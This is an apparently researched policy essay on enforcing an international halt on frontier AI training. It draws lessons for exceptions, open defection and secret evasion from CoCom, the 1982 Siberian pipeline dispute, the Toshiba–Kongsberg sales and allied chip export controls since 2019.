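Every exception should expire. Under the MIRI draft, an emergency change to the training limit lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, but an exception has no end date and stands unless a council member vetoes it. An allied coalition could make exceptions lapse after a year unless members renewed them. It would also have to lower the training limit allowed under an exception as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 1.1×10²⁴ after two years to keep the permitted capability constant. A model trained under an exception would still exist after the exception expired, so the exception should confine the model to inspected data centres from the start.

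Members should approve exceptions together, as CoCom's members did for sales to the Soviet bloc, and the applicant should not vote. France and Japan could still trade favours, each voting to exempt the other's champion. If a technical committee published its advice before the vote, such trades would be more embarrassing but still possible.

A cap on total exceptions would work better against members trading approvals. The coalition might allow two excepted training runs a year, neither above 10²⁵ FLOP. France and Japan would then compete with each other and other members for these places, so each would have a reason to find fault with the other's application. The cap has to limit the size of each run as well as the number, because one run of 10²⁶ FLOP is probably more dangerous than ten of 10²⁵.

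The coalition should also publish each exception's holder, purpose, site, amount of compute and expiry date. Companies could keep their code and data confidential. Pesticide Action Network was able to attack the American exemption within two weeks of the vote because the tonnages were public. No defence ministry would accept this rule for a secret data centre, so members would have to either refuse all defence exemptions or grant them without knowing their size.

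## How governments defect openly: the Siberian pipeline dispute

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest historical example of what a halt coalition would ask of exporters. From 1950 to 1994 its members agreed which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and ruled on one another's requests for exceptions. In 1982 four of them, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy, openly refused to follow an American embargo on equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline. The United States penalised their companies but gave up within five months.

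### How CoCom worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and probably not on any written agreement, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress. Members had no legal duty to carry out its decisions. They also kept its work quiet because publicity might have forced some European governments to leave.

American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under an American law, countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc could lose their aid, but no president ever used this power.

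Members kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. The number of embargoed items fell from 285 in January 1952 to 149 in 1976, as European members pressed for more trade. Decisions had to be unanimous, and each government enforced them through its own export laws.

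A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government, which took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris. Members approved most requests. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and refused 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. The United States also submitted the most requests, nearly half of the total in the 1970s, probably because American companies led the world in computers. At most one of the 101 requests that members refused between 1974 and 1977 was American.

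A French company that wanted to resell American technology also needed a licence from Washington, and some French officials suspected that the long licensing delays helped American competitors. A halt coalition with the same rules would let its leader veto other members' exceptions while obtaining the most exceptions for itself.

A CoCom member that had lost a vote could still export openly by declaring a "national interest exception," which happened about twelve times in thirty years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from CoCom. In late 1981 France approved the sale of electronic controls for the Siberian pipeline and announced that it would not refer the sale to CoCom because the equipment was not strategic.

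### Gas for equipment

The pipeline was to run about 3,000 miles from the Urengoi gas field in Siberia to Western Europe's network. Western companies would supply pipe and compressors, Western banks would lend the Soviet Union the money to buy them, and gas sales would earn the hard currency to repay the loans. European governments wanted to depend less on Middle Eastern oil after the crises of the 1970s.

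According to *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress (Hardt and Gold, 1982), West Germany would buy 10.5 billion cubic metres of gas a year and France 8 billion, both for 25 years. Italy was likely to take 8.5 billion and neutral Austria 1.5 billion. Together these purchases would more than double Western Europe's imports of Soviet gas, which were about 25.5 billion cubic metres in 1980.

Whether this amounted to dependence depends on the measure used. *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew 2019), a history by a former American sanctions official, cites estimates that Soviet gas would supply about 30 per cent of the gas used in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain, but only 5 to 6 per cent of Western Europe's total energy. The existing shares were also disputed. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told colleagues in July 1981 that West Germany already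 got 30 per cent of its gas from the Soviet Union and France 15 per cent.

The equipment orders mattered at least as much as the gas, because Europe was in recession. Hardt and Gold estimated that this pipeline and the Soviet Union's domestic pipelines could bring $10 billion to $15 billion in orders in the first half of the decade. According to The Spectator (1982), 3,200 jobs and £134 million in contracts were at risk in Britain, and West Germany, Italy and France seemed to have far more to lose. One British supplier, John Brown, was at Clydebank in Scotland, where unemployment was close to 20 per cent.

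American officials feared that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis, and that it would spend the proceeds from gas sales on Western technology with military uses. One official estimate put those proceeds as high as $11.1 billion a year. American officials offered Europe coal and help with nuclear power instead, but the Europeans did not accept.

They also disagreed about how hard to push. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Secretary of State Alexander Haig warned in July 1981 that the allies would not cooperate with the strictest options. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had already refused to give up the pipeline. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied that he was "weary of defining our policy on what Schmidt wants". General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured tight controls but advised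 against acting alone.

### From martial law to the June extension

On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of Solidarity, the independent trade union. NATO had planned joint sanctions, including a halt to grain exports, in case the Soviet Union invaded Poland. It had no agreed plan for a crackdown by Poland's own government, and its European members wanted time to find out how far Moscow was responsible.

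On 29 December, President Reagan suspended licences for exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, giving the allies about five hours' notice. The order stopped General Electric from shipping $175 million worth of rotors and other parts to the British, Italian and German companies that were building the pipeline's turbines.

The allies neither joined the embargo nor openly defied it. West Germany had promised not to undermine the American sanctions, but in January its economics minister, Otto Lambsdorff, said the promise covered only new contracts and those in which an American company was the prime contractor. This excluded the existing pipeline contracts, in which General Electric was a subcontractor. Ten days later, Gaz de France signed its 25-year gas contract. The allies did make some concessions. In March the European Community cut imports of about sixty Soviet products by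 some $150 million in total, and by May the rich countries had agreed to charge the Soviet Union more for credit.

Haig's officials then tried to arrange a trade. According to Nephew, France would push for tighter limits on Soviet credit, and in return the United States would support the weak franc and leave the existing pipeline contracts alone. The Pentagon and the National Security Council staff opposed any such deal, and Reagan did not honour the part about the franc. President Mitterrand announced that France would do no more.

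On 18 June Reagan extended the embargo to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The legal basis, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), was that General Electric's European licensees had agreed to follow American regulations when selling its technology to other countries. The main target was Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company and the only licensee able to make the missing rotors itself.

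The extension applied to contracts that companies had already signed and to work on European soil. A CIA assessment, *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), found that these two features especially angered the allies. It also judged that the sanctions had made finishing the pipeline a matter of national prestige.

### Governments order their companies to deliver

European companies began to comply, because many of them valued American customers and suppliers more than one Soviet order, and their governments had to overrule them. On 22 July France ordered companies to honour their contracts and make all deliveries due in 1982 on schedule. Two days later Italy said its contracts would be honoured. In early August Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade to order four companies, three of them American subsidiaries, to deliver. It added two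 more companies in September. West Germany relied on public support and credit. On 13 July its banks agreed to lend the Soviet Union $1.13 billion for German equipment, with a government guarantee.

On US government orders, Dresser France's parent company in Dallas told it to stop work on 21 compressors for the pipeline, but the French government told it to finish them, under a 1959 law that allowed the state to requisition a company's services. Three of the compressors left Le Havre on a French freighter in August.

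Washington responded by barring Dresser France and the state-owned company Creusot-Loire from receiving any American goods, services or technology. On 31 August four senior officials, including George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, advised Reagan to soften the penalties. Italian, British and German companies that shipped turbines and compressors over the next five weeks lost access only to American oil and gas equipment and technology. The more companies defied the embargo, the more a broad ban would have hurt the American firms that supplied them.

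The political scientist Lisa Martin calls what the Europeans did "negative bandwagoning", because each government found it easier to refuse once others had. Nephew, who relies heavily on her account, thinks the Reagan administration might have won over one or two governments separately. It instead gave them a common cause by confronting them all together.

### What the allies gave in return

By the autumn the Soviet Union was making its own 25-megawatt turbines in Leningrad. The Reagan administration still expected a delay of up to two years, but an economist at Brookings had told Congress in July that the embargo alone was unlikely to delay the pipeline significantly.

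Minutes of the National Security Council (1982) meeting on 9 November show why the president's advisers wanted to settle. Shultz expected the Soviet Union to complete the pipeline eventually, and thought that sanctions still in place when it did would look like failure. The commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, believed the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken as companies found ways around them. He also worried that Alsthom-Atlantique would replace General Electric in the world market.

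Reagan lifted the December and June measures on 13 November. In a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), he announced that the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy. They would also strengthen controls on strategic goods and work towards a common policy on export credit.

The allies had conceded very little in return. Weinberger had told the president four days earlier that, apart from the pause in gas contracts, the text was "an agreement to consider an agreement". Several governments had asked for side letters protecting deals already in progress. France announced that it "was not a party to the agreement", according to the New York Times summaries in Ultimate70s' *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982). The two sides did not resolve whether American law could bind European companies.

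The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 66* (1982) states that the president cancelled the sanctions "on the expectation of firm allied commitments". He had given up his leverage before he had those commitments. Over the next six months, European companies signed another $1.5 billion in contracts with the Soviet Union.

### American grain and American tractors

The allies' most damaging complaint was that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. President Carter had restricted these sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, ended it in 1981. His sanctions that December suspended talks on a new long-term grain agreement but let sales continue. In August 1982 a British minister told the House of Lords that it was "quite inequitable" for the United States to sell grain while its allies bore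 the brunt of the pipeline sanctions (Hansard, 1982).

Reagan argued that the grain embargo had failed partly because other countries sold the Soviet Union what American farmers could not. The Europeans made much the same argument about turbines. The two trades differed because Moscow spent hard currency on grain and would earn it from gas, but turbine manufacturers in places like Clydebank were still losing orders.

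The handling of tractor sales made matters worse. In 1981 Reagan asked Japan to stop the manufacturer Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. Ten days after the Japanese prime minister agreed, Nephew writes, the Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American rival, Caterpillar, to make the same kind of sale. The licence covered 200 machines worth $80 million, on condition that nobody used them on the export pipeline. When the December sanctions blocked Caterpillar's sale, Japan let Komatsu go ahead.

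### Who broke ranks?

In Weinberger's view, the allies relied on American protection against the Soviet Union while lending the Soviets money at 7.8 per cent. The Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* put that at about half the market rate. Lambsdorff also seems to have tried to interpret the German promise so that it kept its wording but no longer committed Germany to anything.

The other view is that the United States changed the terms by itself. *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's history of CoCom, distinguishes a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of military value, from economic warfare, which aims to weaken the adversary's whole economy. The allies had accepted a strategic embargo but had long since stopped supporting economic warfare. Mastanduno's chapter on these events describes them as the "renewal and rejection of economic warfare". CoCom survived the dispute,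 and its members tightened its controls later in the decade.

The second view fits June 1982 better. No CoCom decision obliged the allies to stop the pipeline, and Haig had told the president that the pipelayers were not under CoCom control. The United States was still asking the allies to consider joint controls on oil and gas equipment when it lifted the sanctions. Weinberger's complaint applies better to the previous winter, when West Germany made a promise and then narrowed it. Both sides could claim to be keeping their word because nobody had settled beforehand what the allies were obliged to do. A halt coalition could avoid some of these disputes by writing down which goods it controls, whether existing contracts are exempt and whose law applies.

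Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* examines why allies join sanctions. She tested her argument on 99 cases since 1945 and on four detailed studies, including one of the pipeline dispute. She concludes that other countries are more likely to cooperate when the leading country's commitment is credible, which depends mainly on its willingness to bear heavy costs and on the involvement of international institutions. In 1982 the United States met neither condition, because it shielded its farmers from the cost of the sanctions and bypassed CoCom.

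### When governments refuse in the open

The pipeline dispute suggests that members defect openly when they disagree with the leader about the threat, expect to lose more than it does, and see it exempt itself. The leader's exemption probably matters less than disagreement about the threat. Allied officials had complained for years about American exceptions and delays in CoCom, but they stayed because the West German and French governments agreed that weapons technology should be kept from Moscow. Resentment of American privileges threatened the coalition once the allies also doubted the purpose of the sanctions.

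Even then, the allied governments hedged through the first half of 1982. They defied Washington only when it gave orders to companies on their territory in June. Before that, a government could disagree quietly by letting its factories carry on. Afterwards, the factories would stop unless the government intervened, so doing nothing meant complying. A coalition leader that lets allies comply partially may get less than it wants, but is less likely to provoke an open break.

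Open defection also helped the coalition, because everyone knew which companies had shipped what and the governments could negotiate about it. In the same years, Toshiba Machine of Japan was secretly selling milling machines to the Soviet Union, and the governments had no chance to negotiate about those sales while they remained secret.

The pipeline dispute is least like a halt in who bears the losses. The pipeline sanctions cost General Electric and Caterpillar some orders, but Europe would have suffered the largest losses. A halt would stop frontier training at the American companies that lead the field. An American president who closed those programmes would bear the kind of heavy cost that Martin thinks makes a commitment credible, and a Dutch government could hardly compare that to the grain trade. It might make the comparison if American companies went on earning billions from models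 they had trained before the halt while ASML turned customers away, or if the Pentagon obtained a defence exemption.

The pipeline was also a matter of trade, and one more shipment of turbines could not cause a catastrophe. That made it easier for allies to put jobs first.

A refusal could also do more harm under a halt. Drezner (2000) reports that statistical studies have found no positive link between cooperation among sanctioning countries and the success of their sanctions. But these studies measure success by whether the target changed its policy under pressure. A halt coalition would need to keep equipment from the target whether or not its policy changed. The Soviet Union could replace foreign turbines with its own within a year or so, whereas a country that cannot make advanced lithography machines would gain far more from one supplier's defection.

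American threats might work better now than they did in 1982. Today's American chip rules reach foreign companies that use American technology. Nephew wrote in 2019 that European governments had become less willing to confront Washington and that their companies still deferred to it, but he called this cooperation brittle. Companies also complied at first in 1982.

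## How firms defect in secret: the Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

By 1984 Toshiba Machine had delivered eight milling machines to Leningrad in breach of CoCom's rules. The machines were well suited to making quiet submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, had supplied the computers that controlled the four largest. Japanese and Norwegian officials allowed the exports because the companies lied about what they were selling, whereas the French and British governments had chosen defiance in the pipeline dispute.

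### Nine axes described as two

In 1979 or 1980 (accounts differ), the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, to find a supplier of propeller milling machines. Wako approached Toshiba Machine. Japanese export officials were already watching Wako because it traded with Vietnam, as Wicken recounts in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), a Norwegian defence study. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, therefore took over the negotiations. The Soviet buyers specified that Kongsberg should supply the controllers, and told both manufacturers that they wanted equipment of a standard that CoCom did not allow.

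Each machine stood two storeys high, weighed over 100 tonnes and could shape a propeller up to 11 metres across. It could move or turn its cutting tool or the workpiece in nine directions (axes) at once, which let it follow the complicated curve of a propeller blade. CoCom allowed the export of controllers for two axes, or three with special permission.

The companies signed in April 1981. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, counts five contracts, including a five-year service agreement and finder's fees for Wako. Toshiba Machine's four machines cost $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), and Kongsberg's contract was worth about $2 million. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electric utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian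 trade ministry that its controllers were the two-axis version it made for Eastern customers. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more propeller machines, which had five axes, for $10.7 million and described them as drilling machines.

Customs officers in Japan and Norway checked the paperwork but not the crates. Over eighteen months, engineers from both countries made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to inspect them. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed none of this at the time.

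The division of Kongsberg that made the controllers had lost money for years and was close to shutting down. Its sales manager for communist countries, Bernard John Green, said it would not have won the Toshiba order if it had obeyed CoCom. But this order and three others like it were worth only 16 million kroner, about 7 per cent of the division's sales in 1982. Wicken adds that many European engineers saw CoCom's rules as a way to protect American industry. According to The Christian Science Monitor, an American law firm investigated and found that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised the sales.

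### Why propellers matter to a submarine

Sound travels much farther than light through seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. One acoustics expert said a listener off Virginia could hear a single watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar.

Propellers make noise in two main ways. When the blades turn fast enough, vapour bubbles form around them and collapse, which engineers call cavitation. The blades also produce a regular tone as they cut through the disturbed water behind the hull. Swept-back blades are quieter because they work better in that water and can turn more slowly, but they have to be cut accurately. A multi-axis machine can repeatedly cut them this accurately with little finishing by hand. Even with a good propeller, a submarine still makes noise from its engines, its pumps and the water flowing past its hull.

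### A letter to Paris

Hitori Kumagai had represented Wako in Moscow and helped install the machines. He left the company in 1985 and told CoCom what he knew in a letter that December. Japanese officials said he had first demanded money to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sales from a series of clues rather than from his letter, and King's College London says both accounts may be partly true. But *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, dates the first American intelligence to early or mid-1986, after Kumagai's letter.

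CoCom passed the letter to Japan, which took 17 months to admit the breach. Japan denied the breach when the United States complained in 1986. That December a senior Pentagon official, Fred Iklé, took better evidence to Tokyo, but the government relied on information from Toshiba to reject it. It denied the charge again early in 1987. Japan began a full investigation only in April, after the American defence secretary had contacted his Japanese counterpart and the American press had the story. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in May. The company's president resigned, as did the chairman and president of its parent, Toshiba Corporation.

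Norway learned of the accusation in January 1987 and moved faster, although it was sceptical too. Its defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, explained that there had been "several calls before about wolves where there were no wolves". The trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's export applications and found no sign of a breach, but Kongsberg had written the applications itself, so they were unlikely to reveal one. Police took over in March and confirmed the American account within weeks.

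The Norwegian police at first charged only Green, which infuriated members of Congress. Breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime under Norwegian law, so the police could charge only people who had lied to the ministry. Under American pressure, they then went through 10,000 pages of company records, and by October they had charged three people.

### What else the Norwegian police found

The police examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974 and concluded that selling 112 of them had broken CoCom's rules. Most had gone to toolmakers in other allied countries, which fitted them to their own machines and re-exported them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. American Senate staff demanded investigations from France, Italy, West Germany, Britain and Japan. The report also cited signs that American companies had broken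 the rules.

The figure of 112 makes the problem look larger and more deliberate than it was. Kongsberg sold 32 of the controllers before 1976, when CoCom's members had not yet agreed what the rules covered, and the police did not blame it for these sales. Another 55 controlled three axes. Governments usually licensed such sales when a company asked, but Kongsberg had not asked. Wicken thinks only 17 of the 141 gave the Soviet Union technology that CoCom meant to withhold. Ten of those went through a French toolmaker and four through Toshiba Machine. Even so, companies in several allied countries took part in a banned trade for years, and their governments did not stop it.

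### Light sentences and a smaller ban

In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and gave the two executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year. TIMEWELL (2026), a company that offers export-compliance checks, notes that the time limit for prosecuting the machine exports themselves had already run out. MITI also barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, more than three times the value of both sets of machines.

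Members of Congress wanted much more, and some smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. One senator proposed permanently banning all Toshiba and Kongsberg products, but the Senate rejected the proposal 78 to 19. In June 1987 it voted instead to ban imports from both corporate groups for two to five years and to seek compensation for the cost of better submarine detection.

American companies, including IBM, General Electric and Motorola, then lobbied against the ban. Many depended on Toshiba parts, and Toshiba employed about 4,000 people in the United States. The Reagan administration also opposed it, arguing that allies might retaliate or lose interest in CoCom. The trade act of August 1988 banned imports for three years, but only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, which Norway had already closed. The parent companies lost American government contracts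 for three years, with exceptions. Toshiba Corporation, which sold more than $2 billion of goods a year in the United States, kept its access to American consumers.

### What Japan and Norway changed

Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three. It planned to increase its licensing staff from 34 to 80. Norway's government promised to make breaches of CoCom's rules a crime. It also proposed to extend the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten, increase its number of licensing officials by half and check companies' internal procedures at random.

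American pressure probably contributed to these reforms, which both governments announced while Congress was debating sanctions. Nearly three years later, the National Academies described Japan's controls as far more rigorous than before. But MITI still made the decisions. It was supposed to consult the foreign ministry about sensitive exports, but a senior official there told The Christian Science Monitor that whether MITI did so was "entirely up to them".

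### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quiet?

American politicians said the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth. Pentagon officials estimated that restoring the American advantage would cost $25 billion to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to calculate it.

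Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s. Norway's defence research establishment estimated that their noise halved every three years, which would reduce it twentyfold in about thirteen years without a sudden breakthrough. The quieter Sierra class appeared in 1984, shortly after the first two Toshiba machines began work at the end of 1983, so Soviet engineers must have designed it before then. The same shipyard had also been using Kongsberg controllers on five-axis French machines since the mid-1970s. American officials contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the Toshiba sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

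Espionage also helped the Soviet Union make its submarines quieter. John Walker, an American naval officer, ran a spy ring for seventeen years that told the Soviet Union how easily the US Navy could track them. The navy secretary, John Lehman, held the ring responsible "in no small measure" for the Soviet progress. The ring may also have prompted the order for the milling machines, since Soviet planners now knew how much propeller noise helped the US Navy track their submarines.

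The machines still had some value. Norwegian experts, who had reached agreement with their American colleagues, thought Soviet workers could already finish a quiet propeller by hand, but only slowly. The Soviet navy had about 300 submarines to equip, so it would benefit from making good propellers faster. This is the most convincing account of the damage, although Norway had an interest in a low estimate.

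Some Americans had an interest in a high estimate of the damage. *The Toshiba Case* describes defence officials leaking intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines, and members of Congress using it in their quarrel with Japan over trade. Wicken notes that the scandal also came at a convenient time for the Pentagon's export control office, which was fighting a bill to loosen its controls.

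### How a company can cheat a government that complies

In 1987 Norway had six officials to license exports and Japan had 34, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. With so few staff, Norway and Japan had to rely on what companies told them. For years, Kongsberg's applications did not state how many axes a controller had, but referred to a list the company had submitted in 1977, which described the product as outside the embargo.

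The officials also worked for ministries that wanted exports to grow. MITI alone decided on licences in Japan, and a Japanese newspaper reported that a MITI employee had written a memo for Toshiba on how to get around CoCom. In 1986, some months after Kumagai's letter, the Norwegian trade minister attended the opening of Kongsberg's new sales office in Moscow. Researchers at King's College London think Kongsberg's links to the state made investigators reluctant to look further.

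Governments also trusted one another's checks. Under CoCom's system, an importing member certified that it would not let goods be re-exported without permission, and the exporting member left enforcement to that partner. Norway could treat its controllers as a sale to Japan and rely on MITI to watch where they went next, and MITI in turn relied on Toshiba Machine.

Both governments probably acted in good faith until the end of 1985, but after that Japan had a detailed accusation from an insider and chose to accept the company's denial. A government that was deceived at first may later protect the company, because admitting the breach would expose the government's own failure.

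### Chips, cloud access and research

A halt coalition would have to control things that are much easier to hide than a 100-tonne machine. Sixteen H100s, which would fit in two servers, could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in two years. The first Toshiba machines had been running for more than three years when Japan admitted the sale. With a similar delay, the owner of those two servers could finish an illegal training run before any government acknowledged that the chips were missing.

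American companies would need watching too. In just over two years from 1982, American officials uncovered 2,851 attempts to export technology illegally from the United States, worth $177 million. Many breaches of a halt would be careless rather than planned. TIMEWELL cites Japanese government figures for fiscal 2024 in which the most common cause of export-control violations, at 32 per cent, was that a company had never checked whether its product was controlled or had assumed it was not.

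Renting chips through the cloud would be harder to police than shipping them, because no chips cross a border. A forbidden developer could set up a company in a member state, tell a data centre that it was designing medicines, and train a general-purpose model there. The false description would deceive officials as Toshiba Machine's two-axis licence application did. Because the paperwork would look normal, officials would have to compare what the customer said with what its chips were doing.

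Research would be hardest to control. Kongsberg sent staff to Leningrad to teach the shipyard how to use its system, and a researcher could similarly pass on a forbidden training method in conversation. The coalition would often depend on insiders to report violations, so it would need to give them safe ways to do so. Even then, it could not count on prompt reports. Managers, salesmen and engineers at several companies knew about the Leningrad machines, but as far as anyone has established, only Kumagai reported them, more than four years after the companies signed the deal.

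Evidence of a secret sale might still fall short of proof. In 1987 the CIA found evidence, which it considered strong but not conclusive, that Toshiba Corporation itself had been passing microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since 1979. Japan denied it, and a Pentagon spokesman said the deals had not gone through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*. One defence official wanted the CIA to report only what it could prove in court. If a halt coalition set the same standard, it might be unable to act until the forbidden model had been trained.

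## Allied resistance to American chip controls since 2019

Chip controls are the closest precedent for a halt, because they involve many of the same companies and governments. Since 2019 the United States has asked the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to keep advanced chips, or the machines that make them, away from China. All three have largely complied, though often later and on narrower terms than American officials wanted. In November 2026 the Dutch government resisted more firmly, opposing a bill in Congress that would apply American rules to ASML if the Netherlands did not adopt them itself.

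### The Dutch and Japanese bargains

ASML's most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon. Its older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which cannot print such fine lines in one pass. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, but the licence expired in mid-2019 before the machine shipped.

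American officials could not themselves forbid ASML from selling an EUV machine to China, because their rules covered a foreign machine only if controlled American content made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and ASML's reportedly had less. They lobbied the Dutch government instead, and reportedly gave it intelligence about what China might do with the technology. The Netherlands never renewed ASML's export licence. Letting it lapse was less conspicuous than banning the sale, so the government could do what Washington wanted without openly taking sides. ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

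In October 2022 the United States stopped its own companies from supplying China's most advanced chip factories. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research worried that foreign competitors would take their customers. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an arrangement in Washington but have never published it.

Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment. They did not single out China, but they set lighter procedures for exports to 42 friendly countries. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September and covered only ASML's more advanced DUV machines, which the government let the company keep delivering until the end of the year. Chinese buyers therefore had almost 15 months between the American rules of October 2022 and the end of permitted Dutch deliveries.

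American officials also wanted controls on older machines. In October 2023 they lowered the content threshold to zero for some DUV machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so a single controlled American part was enough to require an American licence. Machines that the exporting country already controlled were exempt. In September 2024 the Netherlands regained authority over these exports by adopting the American policy and adding the machines to its own list, which allowed ASML to apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

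A broader rule in December 2024 used the same incentive. This foreign direct product rule extended American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, a claim related to the one that had angered Europe in 1982. It exempted equipment from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea or Taiwan.

The servicing of machines already in China remained a separate dispute. These machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers, so refusing service would gradually reduce what Chinese factories could produce. American officials have pressed for tighter limits since 2024, but ASML still maintains machines there. Servicing would matter even more under a halt, since withholding it is one of the few ways to affect a machine that a member sold years ago.

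### Buying before the deadline

ASML's results show how much equipment China bought while governments negotiated. The values below are ASML's total machine sales in each quarter multiplied by China's share of them.

| Quarter | Stage of the controls | China's share of machine sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | Three governments reach their arrangement | 8% | €0.4 billion |
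| July–September 2023 | First Dutch rules begin | 46% | €2.4 billion |
| January–March 2024 | Grace period for better DUV machines has ended | 49% | €1.9 billion |
| July–September 2024 | Dutch rules extend to older DUV machines | 47% | €2.8 billion |
| January–March 2025 | First full quarter after the December 2024 rule | 27% | €1.5 billion |

ASML's annual sales in China, including service, rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024. Over the same period, China's purchases from all chip toolmakers rose from roughly $28 billion to $50 billion.

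Buyers who expect a ban have good reason to order early, but not all of this was stockpiling. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs, and many of the machines went to factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The controls never covered those sales, so the figures are not evidence of breaches.

The evidence that one ally's suppliers replaced another's is weaker. Applied Materials' Chinese sales stayed at about $7.2 billion in its 2022 and 2023 financial years. At Tokyo Electron, which makes some competing machines, China's share of sales rose from about a quarter to more than 40 per cent between the years ending in March 2023 and March 2024. Some Chinese factories probably switched to Japanese equipment, but a slump in memory chips had also cut Tokyo Electron's orders from other countries, which by itself raised China's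 share. Applied Materials' Chinese sales then rose too, to about $10 billion in 2024.

A halt coalition that announced its export rules in January and enforced them in September would invite the same rush. It would do better to stop deliveries on the day of the announcement and compensate companies for the cancelled orders.

### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea had a different problem, because its companies own large factories in China. Samsung makes roughly 40 per cent of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes a similar share of its working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi. These factories depend on American equipment, so the October 2022 rules could have slowly made them obsolete.

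Washington gave both companies a one-year exemption, replaced it with an open-ended one in 2023, and announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the open-ended exemption at the end of the year. It then gave them annual licences for 2026. Washington alone decides whether to renew them, and each renewal gives American officials another chance to ask South Korea for something else.

The South Korean government has been reluctant to give its companies orders. In 2023 American officials reportedly asked it to stop Samsung and SK hynix from taking over their American competitor Micron's Chinese customers if China banned the company. China restricted purchases from Micron that May, and a Korean trade official said the response was up to the companies. South Korea had made no promise to restrain them, so this was at most free-riding, not defection.

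In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, including Korean memory made with American technology. This let it control a Korean product without South Korea adopting its own rule, although it still depended on Korean companies to comply.

### Ranking the allies: the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, describes as a tiered, worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It sorted countries into three groups:

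- The United States' 18 closest partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, with room for more if their governments or companies accepted security conditions.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost completely shut out.

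Ten EU members were in the first group and the other seventeen were in the second. The second group included Poland, even though it spent a larger share of its GDP on defence than any other NATO member. The ranking also divided the EU's single market, since a company could build a large data centre much more easily in Germany than in Poland. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission objected that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk, a phrase it used again in June 2026.

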